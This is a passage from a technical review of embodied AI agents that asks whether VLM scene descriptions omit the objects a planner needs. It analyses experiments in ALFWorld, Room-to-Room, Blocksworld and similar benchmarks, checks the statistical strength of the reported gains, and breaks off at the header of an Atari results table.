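The text agents above all received text without errors, which a describe-then-plan system never gets from a VLM. Yang and colleagues tested EMMA and Reflexion with increasingly noisy observations. They replaced each of EMMA's images with an enlarged random crop of it, and swapped random words in Reflexion's text for arbitrary ones. As the noise increased, Reflexion's success rate fell much more than EMMA's, even though Reflexion had started out ahead. They attribute this to the vision encoder's ability to filter out noise in an image,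 whereas an LLM has to work with whatever words it receives.

This is a good reason not to read the table as showing that text is better, though the two kinds of damage are hard to compare. A cropped image of a kitchen is still a coherent picture of part of the kitchen, and may still contain the mug. If an arbitrary word replaces "mug" in a sentence, the sentence stops making sense at the word the agent needs, and a changed number can make a command fail. VLMs also make a different kind of error. They write fluent sentences that leave out the phone, and the planner can't tell from such a sentence that something is missing.

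### What a fair comparison would need

The confounds suggest a better design, with three versions of each episode. In one, the agent reads the full simulator text. In another, it reads text that lists only the objects visible in the current image. In the last, it gets the image itself. If S stands for the success rate in each version, the total gap splits into two parts:

S(full text) − S(image) = [S(full text) − S(visible text)] + [S(visible text) − S(image)]

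The first bracket measures how much the agent gains from facts the camera couldn't supply. The second measures how much it loses by having to get visible facts from pixels. For the second bracket to measure only that loss, the agent would need the same weights, the same amount of practice with each kind of input, and the same number of attempts. The object numbers, command list and reports on past actions would also have to be the same in every version.

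The tools for this already exist. Xu and colleagues created training answers for RoboAgent from the simulator's scene graph, keeping only the objects that appear in the image's segmentation mask, which records which object each pixel belongs to. In the bathroom scene, a filter like this would keep the spray bottle and remove the other three objects. Researchers would still have to choose a minimum size, because an object appears in the mask even if it covers only a handful of pixels. They could set that limit by checking which objects people can name in the same images.

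Even this design wouldn't isolate the failure with the cellphone. EMMA, RL4VLM and RoboAgent each give the goal and the image to a single VLM, so their scores don't measure what a description written without knowledge of the goal leaves out. Measuring this would require a fourth version of each episode, in which a VLM describes the image under a fixed prompt and the planner reads the description. The planner would have to stay the same while the description changed.

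## Experiments that change how the scene is described

If omissions in the description make an agent fail, describing the same scene differently should change how often it succeeds. The VIPER and PRISM papers test this in ALFWorld. In both, a frozen VLM (one whose weights never change) describes each image, and an LLM learns to act on the text.

### Changing the captioner or the planner

Aissi and colleagues gave VIPER's VLM one fixed prompt, "Describe in detail the image", and trained the LLM in two stages. The LLM first learned to copy a rule-based expert's successful episodes, which brought the agent to 72%. It was then trained by trial and error, for about 200 hours per kind of task on four high-end GPUs, which brought the agent to the 75% mentioned earlier.

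They also swapped the parts, using only the first stage of training.

| Captioner | Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Florence-2 (220 million parameters) | Mistral (7 billion) | 72% |
| Idefics-2 (8 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) | 70% |
| Florence-2 (220 million) | Llama (1 billion) | 57% |

Idefics-2 has 36 times as many parameters as Florence-2, yet the agent scored two points lower with it. Using the smaller planner lowered the agent's score by 15 points. Aissi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than perception here, which counts against the view that agents fail because VLMs leave out visual details.

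Another possible explanation for the result is that both captioners left out much the same objects, since neither received the goal. A larger VLM can recognise more of the objects on a table and still describe only the table. In that case, swapping captioners would be a poor test of how much the missing details matter.

The comparison also has limitations. The prompt for Idefics-2 asked for "all objects present", so the two VLMs had different instructions. The smaller planner's deficit was partly due to training, since trial and error later raised its scores by 2 to 26 points, depending on the task type, compared with 3 to 9 points for Mistral.

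The wording of the prompt affects what a description includes. Given a plain question about what an image of a bathroom shows, Florence-2 produced "A bathroom with a sink, toilet and bathtub in it." The prompt chosen for VIPER added a tap, a shower, a towel, a wall and "some other objects". When the prompt requested a paragraph, the description included two mirrors, a towel rack and a green soap dish, along with remarks about the colour scheme. An agent that needs the soap dish would do better with the paragraph. Aissi and colleagues chose between the prompts by reading the descriptions, without comparing success rates.

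Some of VIPER's failures do involve omissions. Besides the episode with the missing egg, in another the agent had to put a hot potato in the fridge. The description of the table mentioned a tomato and a box but no potato, and the agent heated a tomato and an apple and put those in the fridge. Aissi and colleagues blame both the description and the planner, which should have kept looking.

They attribute another failure purely to reasoning. The goal was to put a box on a dresser, and the description correctly mentioned the box. But none of the six descriptions they print from that episode mentions a dresser, even though the agent twice chose to go to it, so an omission may have contributed to this failure too.

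### How PRISM asks about the image

PRISM keeps VIPER's division of labour and adds an exchange between the two models before each action. Aissi and colleagues used Idefics-2 as the VLM, and either Mistral or the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the LLM. At each step of an episode:

1. The VLM writes a goal-blind description of the image.
2. The LLM reads the description and the goal, and writes questions about anything the goal requires and the description lacks. Each question must begin "Do you see". If nothing is missing, the LLM writes that it has all the information.
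3. The VLM answers each question from the image. Its prompt asks for a detailed explanation instead of a bare yes or no.
4. The LLM merges the description, questions and answers into a new description. Its prompt tells it to remove contradictions and keep only what the answers confirm.
5. The LLM chooses an action from the merged description, the goal and the last five steps.

The LLM asks two or three questions per step on average. The same LLM handles steps 2, 4 and 5, but the weights adjusted in training are active only in step 5. The agent is therefore never trained to ask questions, and relies on the LLM's general knowledge to choose them.

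In one example, the goal is to put a pen in a drawer. The first description lists a table with a clock, CDs, books "and other items". The LLM generates a question about a pen, and the answer is that a black one is on the table. The merged description keeps the clock, CDs and books, and adds the pen and the fact that no drawer is in view.

### Three descriptions of the same scenes

With Idefics-2 as the VLM and Qwen3 as the planner, Aissi and colleagues compared a goal-blind description, a goal-aware one and PRISM's merged one.

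| Task | Goal-blind | Goal-aware | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Examine under a lamp | 77% | 67% | 77% |
| Clean | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Heat | 74% | 69% | 82% |
| Cool | 62% | 48% | 67% |
| Two objects | 53% | 50% | 62% |
| Average | 69% | 64% | 75% |

Questions raised the average by six points, while stating the goal lowered it by five. With Mistral as the planner, questions raised it from 70% to 77%.

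This helps to explain why Idefics-2, the large captioner in the VIPER paper, brought no benefit there. With the same planner, the score rose by seven points once the LLM could ask Idefics-2 questions. Its descriptions had apparently left out information that it could supply and the planner could use, which swapping it for another captioner couldn't reveal.

A gain of six or seven points is small for a test of 134 episodes. The standard error of a single success rate near 70% is about four points. If the two agents had faced separate sets of episodes, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 points, so a six-point gain could easily be luck. They faced the same episodes, which makes the comparison more sensitive. How much more depends on how many episodes changed in each direction, but Aissi and colleagues report only the totals. The gain amounts to about eight episodes. If questions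 turned eight failures into successes and no successes into failures, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If they turned 18 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

Retraining adds more noise to the scores. Idefics-2 acting alone, after learning from demonstrations, solved 87% of the heating tasks in the VIPER paper and 69% in the PRISM paper, a difference of four episodes out of 23. The same group trained what looks like the same design both times. Two of the table's scores for two-object tasks, 50% and 62%, can't come from a single pass through 17 episodes, so some of the figures may be averages over several runs.

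The gain appeared with both planners, which counts in its favour, but both tests used the same VLM and the same rooms. Aissi and colleagues also had GPT-5 pick which of the three descriptions was closest to the simulator's text. It chose PRISM's 46.6% of the time and the goal-blind one 25.9% of the time. With a different VLM, InternVL, PRISM's share was 66.9%. These comparisons involve many more descriptions than the 134 episodes, but the prompt always lists PRISM's last, and LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position. The simulator's text also includes objects that the camera can't see.

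### Why stating the goal made things worse

A goal-aware prompt failed to fix the VLM's descriptions. It told the VLM that it was a robot with a certain goal, and instructed it to "Identify the key elements to reach the goal" and then describe the image. A model can follow the first instruction by naming the objects in the goal, even if they are not in the image.

This may explain the invented CD described earlier. The goal-blind description of that scene listed a table with cups, a laptop and a candle, and some frames in the background. The goal-aware description left out the candle and added the CD.

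For a planner, a description that invents a CD can be worse than one that overlooks a real CD. If the description omits the CD, the agent can keep searching, but if it wrongly places one on the table in front of the agent, the agent has a reason to stop searching and try to pick it up.

Aissi and colleagues print all three descriptions for three ALFWorld scenes. The goal-aware description left out the target in the two scenes where it was present (a pen and a cellphone) and included a CD in the third scene, where there was none. Stating the goal added one false mention and no true ones, while direct questions got all three targets right. These scenes were chosen as illustrations, so they can't establish how often each error happens. The paper doesn't give the rates of true and false mentions over the whole test, so invented objects are only a likely explanation for the five-point drop. Almost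 half of that drop comes from three cooling episodes.

The 64% figure also comes from only one wording of the prompt. Another goal-aware prompt could tell the VLM to list each object the goal requires and state whether it is visible, which would come close to PRISM's questions. The important factor may be whether the prompt gives the VLM a natural way to report that something is absent.

*Discuss Before Moving* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents DiscussNav, a navigation agent that questions a VLM at every step. To reduce hallucination, it asks open questions instead of asking whether a particular landmark is present. If the directions mention a kitchen, it asks what room is visible in each direction, and if they mention a red carpet, it asks what colours the objects are. These questions direct the VLM to the right kind of detail without suggesting an answer.

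### How good the answers were

PRISM's approach works only if the VLM can answer correctly about things it didn't mention. Aissi and colleagues checked Idefics-2's answers over 1,000 steps against the simulator's records. Precision was 0.91, so about 9% of the model's yes answers were wrong. Recall was 0.93, so it missed about 7% of the objects present. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.92.

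The recall of 0.93 is the best evidence here that the VLM could often see what its description had left out. The LLM is told to ask only about things the description lacks. If it does, the recall mainly measures how often the VLM found omitted objects when asked about them. Much of the perceptual loss in these scenes would then come from the description omitting objects the VLM could see, and less of it from the VLM failing to see them. The true recall might be even higher, because the simulator's records include hidden objects, and a correct "no" about one of those could count as a miss.

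Aissi and colleagues treat the F1 score as an error rate of 8%, but F1 can't be converted to an error rate on its own because it ignores correct "no" answers. With the same precision and recall, about 3% of all answers would be wrong if a fifth of the objects asked about were present, and 13% if four-fifths were. In the second case, more than a third of the questions about absent objects would get a false "yes", which would be a serious problem for a planner deciding whether to keep searching.

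The VLM's wrong answers seem to have done little damage. Aissi and colleagues replaced the LLM's questions with predefined ones from DialFRED, a dataset in which household agents ask for help. Success was 77% whether the VLM answered these questions or the simulator supplied the correct answers, and the scores on each kind of task were also the same.

The LLM's own questions scored two points lower than the predefined ones, a difference of one heating episode and one cooling episode. For a task that involved heating an egg, the predefined questions mentioned a microwave, which ALFWorld uses for heating. The LLM instead asked about "a stove or heating source", which was reasonable for a model with no experience of ALFWorld.

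Better answers didn't prevent most of the remaining failures. The goal-blind agent failed in 31% of episodes. The LLM's questions removed about a fifth of those failures, and predefined questions with correct answers removed about a quarter. On two-object tasks, the VLM's answers had an F1 score of 0.96, among the highest, but the agent had its lowest success rate. The agent may fail these tasks because the planner loses track of what it has moved, or because the useful question is missing from both the LLM's questions and the predefined list.

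### What else the questions could be doing

The questions behind the six-point gain help the planner by confirming that objects are absent as well as by finding overlooked ones, and the published scores don't separate the two effects. When the VLM answers no, the merged description can state that no CDs are visible, whereas a goal-blind description that doesn't mention CDs leaves the planner to guess whether there are any. Confirmed absences might also account for some of the drop in episode length, from 20.9 steps to 17.1, because an agent that knows a place doesn't have what it needs can move on sooner.

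The LLM also rewrites the description after the questions, which could help by itself. A control could have the LLM rewrite the first description with the goal in mind but without the new answers. If that brought the same improvement, querying the VLM about the image again would add little. The ablations in the PRISM paper don't include this control.

One experiment limited the number of questions per step. With at most one, the success rate was 70%, barely above the goal-blind agent's 69%, and with at most three it was 74%. This makes sense if most goals involve several things that a description could omit, such as an egg, something to heat it with and a table to put it on. In the earlier worked example, one question provided most of the benefit, but there the agent needed only one fact.

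The form of the questions also limits the conclusion. "Do you see" works well for asking whether an object is present, but much less well for asking how far away it is, whether a door is open or which of two mugs is already clean. Idefics-2 may also be unusually good at questions about presence. Aissi and colleagues chose it partly for its score on POPE, a benchmark that tests for hallucination with yes-or-no questions about whether objects are in an image.

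Some questions in the Room-to-Room examples make little sense when a VLM receives only the image and the question. One asks whether anything blocks the way to "the door I mentioned earlier". The VLM had no record of an earlier door and answered that nothing blocked the way.

Asking questions makes the agent more reliable but slower. On one high-end GPU, each step took 6.35 seconds with questions and 2.14 without. Aissi and colleagues argue that shorter episodes offset this, but multiplying the time per step by the number of steps gives about 109 seconds per episode with questions, more than twice the 45 seconds without.

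### Finding facts and making them usable

PRISM collects more facts than a goal-blind system and also rewrites them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Aissi and colleagues tested a version that only appends the questions and answers to the first description. They also rebuilt LangNav and DiscussNav for Room-to-Room with PRISM's models. The rebuilt DiscussNav uses PRISM's questions and appends the answers, and the rebuilt LangNav can serve as a baseline that asks no questions.

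| Text given to the planner | ALFWorld | Room-to-Room |
|---|---|---|
| Description without questions | 69% | 32.08% |
| Description with answers appended | 72% | 35.52% |
| Merged description | 75% | 46.08% |

In ALFWorld, collecting the answers and merging them each added three points. Using only the questions and answers, without the first description, gave 70%. The two sources were therefore about equally useful alone, and the agent did best with both, but differences this small are within the noise.

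On Room-to-Room, appending the answers added 3.4 points and merging them added 10.6. This result is much firmer, because the test has 2,349 episodes and the standard error of each score is about one point. Chance can't plausibly explain a gain of more than ten points, even allowing for several episodes sharing a route.

The planner already had the answers in the appended version, and merging them into the description can't add information about the scene, so those 10.6 points must come from making the information easier to use. In navigation, the planner seems to have lost more points by not using facts it had than by lacking facts that the first description left out. Room-to-Room prompts describe several directions at once, so the planner has to search more text for the one detail it needs, such as a staircase.

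A paper co-written by Kononova, of Leiden University, also found that summarising an agent's past trajectory improved its performance by reducing noise, with the LLM's weights held fixed. The summaries covered the agent's history rather than the current scene, so the result supports the general idea of condensing text more than PRISM's specific method.

Merging can also damage a description. In the Room-to-Room example with the two prompt lengths, the agent is told to walk down a flight of stairs. Asked about the view ahead, the VLM answered that a staircase leads downward. In the merged description, the stairs "either lead to other floors or upward", so the agent has lost the detail it needed. In the CD example, the merged description omits the cups, the candle and the frames, and adds a chair, a lamp and a clock that appear in neither the first description nor the printed answers.

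### How other navigation agents compare

The rebuilt DiscussNav allows a controlled comparison, but it is weaker than the original. The original, by Long and colleagues, used GPT-4 as the planner with no training on the task and succeeded 43% of the time, nine points better than NavGPT. PRISM beats that system by only three points, and its planner had learned from demonstrations.

DiscussNav also gives an example in which asking a question recovered a detail. The directions mention a table with a robot arm. Given a fixed prompt, the VLM produced the caption "a robot sitting on top of a desk". It identified the robotic arm after another model picked out the landmarks in the directions and the agent asked about them.

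When Long and colleagues removed the parts of DiscussNav that examine the image, success fell from a reported 43% to 32.46%. Removing the parts that estimate how much of the route is complete lowered it to 32.65%, so examining the image mattered about as much as tracking progress. The size of both drops is uncertain because these versions ran on a smaller set of routes, and the 43% may come from the main test, where the score was identical.

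NavGPT's results show that the missing detail can be a distance as well as an object. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to stop as soon as it saw its destination, because the text didn't include how far away it was. After they added distances, the agent came within range of the goal at some point on 26.4% of routes, up from 23.3%. Successful stops rose by only 0.7 percentage points, so the agent still had trouble judging when it had arrived.

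*LangNav* trained a navigation agent that read text descriptions of its surroundings. With 100 real demonstrations and 10,000 synthetic routes described by GPT-4, the agent succeeded 34% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 23% for the best agent that used visual features. Without the synthetic routes, the same LLM reached only 19%, so text alone gave no advantage, although the paper is sometimes cited as evidence that text is a good substitute for visual features. The improvement came from the synthetic training data, which is much easier to generate as text than as realistic images.

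When training data is plentiful, text agents do worse than agents that use visual features. PRISM's planner could learn from about 14,000 Room-to-Room episodes, and its 46% is far below the 72% of DuET, a visual navigator from 2022. DuET had extra pretraining and builds a map as it goes, so the use of text can't explain the whole 26-point gap. The gap does show that PRISM's questions could be much better.

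### One model or two

If separating description from planning caused the problem, a single-model agent should do better, because it receives the image and the goal together. Aissi and colleagues trained such agents on the same ALFWorld demonstrations and compared each with a describe-then-plan system whose planner was similar in size.

| Pair | Single model | Goal-blind description | With questions |
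|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-2 alone, or Idefics-2 with Mistral | 69% | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen3-VL alone, or Idefics-2 with Qwen3 | 68% | 69% | 75% |

The single models and the goal-blind systems performed equally well, so splitting the agent in two neither caused nor fixed the failures. Performance improved only when the planner could request the information it needed.

The tie is a little surprising, because a single model never has to choose which details to describe without knowing the goal. Perhaps knowing the goal didn't lead these models to look for the right details. Or they may have noticed more but planned less well, and the two effects cancelled out. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Praxis-VLM* that VLMs make surprisingly good decisions when text descriptions replace the visual scene. That makes poor planning a less likely explanation, though their tests didn't use these household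 tasks.

A direct test would be to have the single model answer PRISM's questions itself before it acts. If it also gained six or seven points, the benefit would come from looking at the image again with a specific question and have little to do with having two models. The answer could also differ for larger models. The models compared here have 4 to 8 billion parameters and are much weaker than the frontier models that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested.

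## Experiments that damage or replace perception

Extra questions raised success in ALFWorld by six or seven points, but that gain doesn't measure the total loss from faulty perception. To measure that loss, researchers hold the planner fixed and change only the scene information it receives. They start with oracle perception, a correct list of objects from the simulator. Then they either add controlled errors to the list or have a real model write it, and measure how much success drops as a result.

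Deliberately introducing errors of a known kind into the list shows how many a planner can tolerate. Replacing the list with a real model's output shows how much that model's errors reduce the planner's performance, but not which errors are responsible.

### Dropping objects from a correct list

Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on the PRISM diagnostic benchmark, which is unrelated to the question-asking agent of the same name. The benchmark has 300 household tasks in five simulated apartments. Their reference agent passes a list of visible objects to a memory module, an LLM that summarises progress and predicts which room to visit next. A planning module then picks one of 21 actions.

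The planner can act on an object only if the object is on the current list. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the list of commands could reveal an omitted object.

With GPT-5.2 running both modules on a subset of 45 tasks, the results were:

| Objects on the list | Success rate | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visible objects | 74% | 26.6 | 113,100 |
| A fifth dropped at random | 72% | 26.6 | 108,200 |
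| Two fifths dropped at random | 64% | 31.0 | 126,600 |
| Those a frontier VLM identified | 62% | 34.0 | 211,800 |

With 45 tasks, each task accounts for 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of each success rate is about 6.5 points. The agent completed five or six fewer tasks with the VLM's list. If every changed result was a success turned into a failure, chance would produce a split that lopsided 3% to 6% of the time. The agent completed about one fewer task with the VLM's list than with the 40% random drop, which is too small a difference to rank the two. The number of tasks is also uncertain, because 74% of 45 isn't a whole number and all the success rates for this subset are even numbers, as they would be with 50 episodes.

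### Random and systematic omissions

Lim and colleagues argue that the VLM did more damage because its errors were systematic and tended to involve objects the task needed. The only missed object they name is a refrigerator, in a task that involved filling a container. This example is puzzling because the benchmark's rules list taps and pitchers as the places to fill one. They don't name the VLM or count its misses by object type, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

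The test probably isolates omissions fairly well. The VLM named types of object, and software matched each type to every visible object of that type in the simulator. An invented object would have nothing to match, so this step should have removed most hallucinations. The agent's memory also held a correct inventory of every room, so if the VLM overlooked the refrigerator, the agent still knew that the kitchen had one. Removing the inventory while keeping the lists correct lowered success from 74% to 60%, so the VLM's omissions might have lowered success more if the agent had not had the inventory.

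The token counts fit the idea that the VLM's errors differed in kind from random drops. Tokens per step rose by almost half with the VLM's list but hardly changed with random drops. Lim and colleagues think the planner reasoned longer because it lacked the right objects. Some of the increase could also be the VLM's own tokens, if the count includes them.

Systematic omissions can be worse than random ones. Suppose an agent looks at a kitchen three times, and each look independently drops 40% of the objects. The chance of missing the refrigerator all three times is 0.4³, or about 6%. A VLM that can't recognise this refrigerator misses it every time, so an agent that needs it would fail even if the VLM's recall were 95%, compared with 60% in the random condition.

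Memory helps with random errors for the same reason. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planner that keeps an updated graph of the scene. When researchers randomly added or removed items in its text observations every five steps, its success rate stayed at 93%. The success rate of ReAct, which keeps all its past observations in the prompt, fell from 74% to 62%. A later correct observation can repair the graph, but if the VLM leaves out the same object at every step, the graph will never include it.

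The risk of failure compounds when a task needs several objects, as in the earlier example of three choices in a row. Long-horizon tasks in the PRISM diagnostic benchmark involve 3.7 objects on average, and missing one early can also send the agent to the wrong room and use up some of its 60 steps. Lim and colleagues report that the losses were largest on long-horizon tasks, though the subset contains only 15 such tasks.

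When the agent had correct lists of visible objects, removing its summary of progress lowered success from 74% to 38%, three times the loss caused by the VLM. People succeeded 92% of the time, 18 points more than GPT-5.2 with both the correct lists and the summary.

### How much a navigator can miss

Navigation seems to tolerate more omissions. Xia, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Bottlenecks in VLM-LLM Navigation*, tested a Room-to-Room agent in which GPT-4o plans the route and a faster component carries out each move. They started with correct object lists, which favoured objects that were named in the directions or help identify a room, and then shortened them. On about 600 instructions, the agent succeeded 41.0% of the time with a fifth of each list, 41.5% with two fifths, 41.8% with three fifths and 44.3% with four fifths. Each rate has a standard error of about two points,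 so success varied little with list length.

Xia and colleagues conclude that better perception soon stops helping. The way they removed objects weakens that conclusion. They always cut from the end of a list with a fixed order, so the same objects remained every time. If the main landmarks came first, even a severe cut would have removed little of value. They also report no run with the full lists, so the total effect of the omissions is unknown.

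One experiment tested the component that carries out moves by shifting the 3D box around each object. The success rate was 35.9% when the shifted box had a 5% overlap with the true one and 36.0% when it had an 80% overlap, with slightly lower rates in between. The test environment may partly explain this tolerance. The agent can stop only at Room-to-Room's fixed viewpoints, so a misplaced box often leads it to the same viewpoint as a correct one.

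Output from real perception models led to much worse results than the damaged lists. With it, the planner succeeded 30.2% to 33.7% of the time, below its score with four fifths of the correct list missing. The component that carries out moves scored 23.4% to 26.4%. Xia and colleagues blame false detections and badly proportioned boxes. False detections can make the planner mistake one kind of room for another, and if a model confuses a door's width with its thickness, the agent may head in the wrong direction. The researchers didn't test the effect of false detections by adding false objects to a correct list. The real models may also have missed more important landmarks than the shortened lists did.

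A robot that has to grasp things has less room for error. *WorldSketch* (2026) replayed a VLM's recorded outputs and damaged only the robot's depth measurements. Two centimetres of noise reduced the robot's successes from 20 to 4 in 30 episodes. Losing a random 10% of pixels did no harm, but removing six patches reduced successes from 18 to 11 in 28 episodes. That comparison exaggerates the damage from missing patches, because the robot couldn't re-aim its camera during the replay. Still, scattered gaps are probably easier to fill in from their surroundings than a gap that covers an entire object.

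### Swapping one perception model for another

*StopWatch* (Liu, Tian et al., 2026) reports much larger tests, with 2,309 episodes in which an agent has to find an object such as a vase and stop beside it. The navigation policy receives the camera images and a short text listing the objects in view and the distance to the goal. The researchers kept the policy fixed and had different models write the list. Whenever a model correctly reported the goal, they supplied the true distance.

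| Source of the object list | Recall of the goal | F1 for all objects | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.2% | 48.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 89.7% | 57.8% | 72.9% |
| Their own trained model | 77.9% | 71.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.9% | 58.6% | 81.4% |
| Correct list | – | – | 91.1% |

With GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, the agent still scored almost ten points lower than with a correct list. The paper's own model missed more goals than any other in the table but scored higher than two of them because it reported fewer objects that weren't there. This matches the earlier formula for the phone on the chair, in which extra mentions help only if true ones increase more than false ones.

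In the tests, the paper's model was least reliable at reporting small or thin objects such as hangers, bottles and books, and most reliable with large furniture such as beds and couches. When the agent had correct object lists, the size of the goal made much less difference, so it could reach small objects if it knew they were there. Most of GPT-6 Astra's advantage came from small goals. This is the best evidence here that omissions follow a pattern, which is a problem for household robots because they will often have to fetch small things.

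Liu and colleagues also traced the 703 failures of their complete system, which estimates distance as well. In 241 of them, the agent stopped because of a goal that wasn't in view, and in 183 it underestimated the distance to a real one. They attribute only 62 to a missed goal. That count is probably too low, because they count a miss only if the agent came within a quarter of a metre of the goal and then ran out of steps. If it overlooked the goal from across a room and never went near it, the failure falls into another category.

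### Captions in place of images

Unlike the tests above, *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces images with ordinary prose captions written without access to the task instructions. It uses 870 household tasks, and a rule-based program carries out every agent's actions, so differences in motor skill can't affect the comparison. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 42.1% of tasks when given images and 14.1% when given its own captions instead. With black images it still succeeded on 6.1%, because some tasks can be done from the instructions alone. The captions therefore preserved only about a fifth of the improvement that real images gave over black ones.

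A loss this large is surprising, because trained agents in ALFWorld did about as well from captions as from images. The missing goal can't explain all of it. Captioning each frame separately also makes it hard to tell what changed between frames. In one of the two simulators, the biggest drop, from 73.8% to 19.5%, was on tasks that involve recovering from a failure. An agent has to notice that a cup has slipped from its grasp, for example, and two captions of similar scenes may not make that clear. Captions written for the task would help separate these causes, but Wei and colleagues didn't test any.

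Wei and colleagues also added correct information to the images. A list of the true states and relations of all visible objects raised success by only 2.1 to 3.6 points across ten models. Telling the agents whether their last action had worked raised it by 6.8 to 12.4 points. They caution that the two kinds of help differ in how much information they contain and how directly they bear on the task, so the gains can't be used to rank the agents' abilities. Still, the small gain from the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents working directly from images fail mainly because they overlook visible facts.

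Liu and colleagues, by contrast, gained 22 points by giving the agent correct information. They told it in text whether the goal was in view and how far away it was, which is almost all it needs to decide whether to stop. A full list of a kitchen's contents contains many more facts, but the agent still has to work out which ones matter.

### Three jobs for a VLM

The clearest success for a separate perception model comes from a much simpler setting, Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build a test called BW-PO. Each problem shows front and side photographs of the starting and goal arrangements, and the agent has to produce a valid sequence of moves from one to the other.

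In the hardest six-block problems, a single photograph is ambiguous. A blue block may appear to rest on a red one when it actually rests on a purple block hidden behind the red one. The two photographs together settle the matter. Nguyen and colleagues tried the same VLMs in three roles, each time supplying the names of all the blocks:

- As a planner, the VLM receives all the photographs and the available moves, and writes the plan itself.
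- As a formalizer, it turns the two photographs of each arrangement into one formal description, and a classical planner finds the moves.
- As a perceiver, it only lists the stacks visible in each photograph, from bottom to top. Software combines the two lists and passes the result to the classical planner.

The software breaks each list into claims such as "blue is on purple". It then searches for the arrangement that satisfies the most heavily weighted set of claims, with one strict rule, that two blocks can't occupy the same position. Every claim that block x rests on block y has the weight

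w(x, y) = 2m(x, y) + B · r(x, y)

Here m is the number of times the claim appears in the lists, and r is how many of the two blocks are "reliable", meaning that the lists are always consistent about what is directly above and below them. B is larger than all the ordinary weights of such claims combined, so a claim with a reliable block always outweighs a claim without one. Claims that a space is empty have a lower weight and mostly break ties. In the example, the views conflict over what the blue block rests on, but nothing conflicts with the claims about the purple block, so the software puts the blue block on the purple one.

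| Test | Gemma-4-31B: planner | Formalizer | Perceiver | Gemini-3.1-Pro: planner | Formalizer | Perceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth ambiguity | 1% | 0% | 97% | 73% | 71% | 100% |
| 6 blocks | 82% | 62% | 99% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 blocks | 56% | 20% | 86% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| 20 blocks | 2% | 2% | 22% | 29% | 93% | 100% |
| 40 blocks | 0% | 0% | 1% | 28% | 89% | 90% |
| 100 blocks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 84% |

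A third model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, went from 0% to 95% on depth ambiguity. On that test, the two views conflicted on 31% of the block placements, and one of the two was always right. In their first two roles, Gemma and Qwen chose the right view 50% to 61% of the time, little better than chance. Gemini chose correctly about 92% of the time, and the software almost always did.

Small errors compound quickly because one wrong placement can ruin a plan. A problem contains 3.75 disputed placements on average. If Gemini gets each one right 92% of the time, it should get them all right about 73% of the time, which is close to its actual success rates of 73% and 71%.

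The software's rule about reliable blocks suits this test unusually well because the designers made sure that the two views together always determine the answer. Without the rule, Gemma's success rate fell from 97% to 80%, still far above the rates for the other two roles. The software also depends on good claims, and with the smaller Gemma-4-12B as the perceiver, success was only 13%.

### Omissions in a crowded scene

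As the number of blocks grew, Gemma's main error became omitting placements. At 100 blocks, its precision as a perceiver was 92.3%, but its recall was 9.7%. It missed about nine in ten placements, even though it had the names of all the blocks. Gemini's recall on the same test was 98.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that a scene with more blocks has fewer pixels for each block, which makes the numbers that identify the blocks harder to read. They shrank every photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, so even if 100 blocks filled the image, each would get only about 26 by 26 pixels. Gemini's score shows that the photographs still contained enough detail, but Gemma may have needed a closer view. Gemma may also have run out of tokens before it finished answering. It used an average of 58,000 tokens per problem, or 29,000 for each arrangement, which is close to its reasoning limit of 32,768. The study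 marks answers that were cut off as wrong.

At 20 blocks, Gemma had a recall of 86.7% and still solved 22% of the problems. If each of the 40 placements in a problem had an independent 86.7% chance of being right, Gemma would have solved fewer than 1%. Its misses must have been bunched, with some scenes complete and others full of gaps. Each set of 110 problems reuses 11 photographed arrangements. A model that read five of them perfectly would solve 18% of the problems, and one that read six perfectly would solve 27%. Bunched errors therefore do less damage than scattered ones when they leave whole scenes correct, but more when they fall on the object that every plan needs.

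### Why separation worked

Aissi and colleagues attribute missing details to the loose coupling between a VLM and its planner. In BW-PO, the perceiver is even more loosely coupled to the planner. It receives no information about which moves are possible or which blocks have to move, and it is queried only once. Yet it did at least as well as the other roles on every test.

It could do this because its question was narrow and had a complete answer. Every block matters in Blocksworld, so a full list of stacks is enough for any goal. A description of a furnished room has no obvious end point, so a VLM told to "Describe the scene in detail" has to choose what to mention. PRISM's "Do you see" questions are also narrow, but they depend on the planner because nobody knows in advance which objects a household task will need. Coupling the two models is one way to find the right question, but it is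 unnecessary when the designers already know what to ask.

The perceiver did better partly because of the narrow question and partly because software combined the views, which probably accounts for most of the gain on depth ambiguity. Gemini's results at 100 blocks are better evidence that the question itself helped. As a formalizer, Gemini had a recall of 40.7% and left out about a third of the placements, compared with about 1% as a perceiver. But at that size the narrow question lowered Gemma's recall from 19.3% to 9.7%, while raising its precision from 34.7% to 92.3%.

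Liu and colleagues also found that separating perception from action helped. A single model that listed the objects and then chose the action succeeded 50.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for two separately trained models. With no list, the policy succeeded 63.6% of the time. However, their perception model received the name of the goal, and the policy still received the images, so it didn't depend entirely on the list.

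### When a model's own list misleads it

Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, tested whether a VLM that already has the image benefits from listing the objects first. Three models from 2024 and 2025 played Atari games from the image alone, with their own list of objects and coordinates, or with a correct list from the game's memory. A further version had the correct list and no image. In Space Invaders, where 20 to 50 objects can be on screen, the scores were:

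| Model | Image only | Image and own list | Image and correct list | Correct list only |
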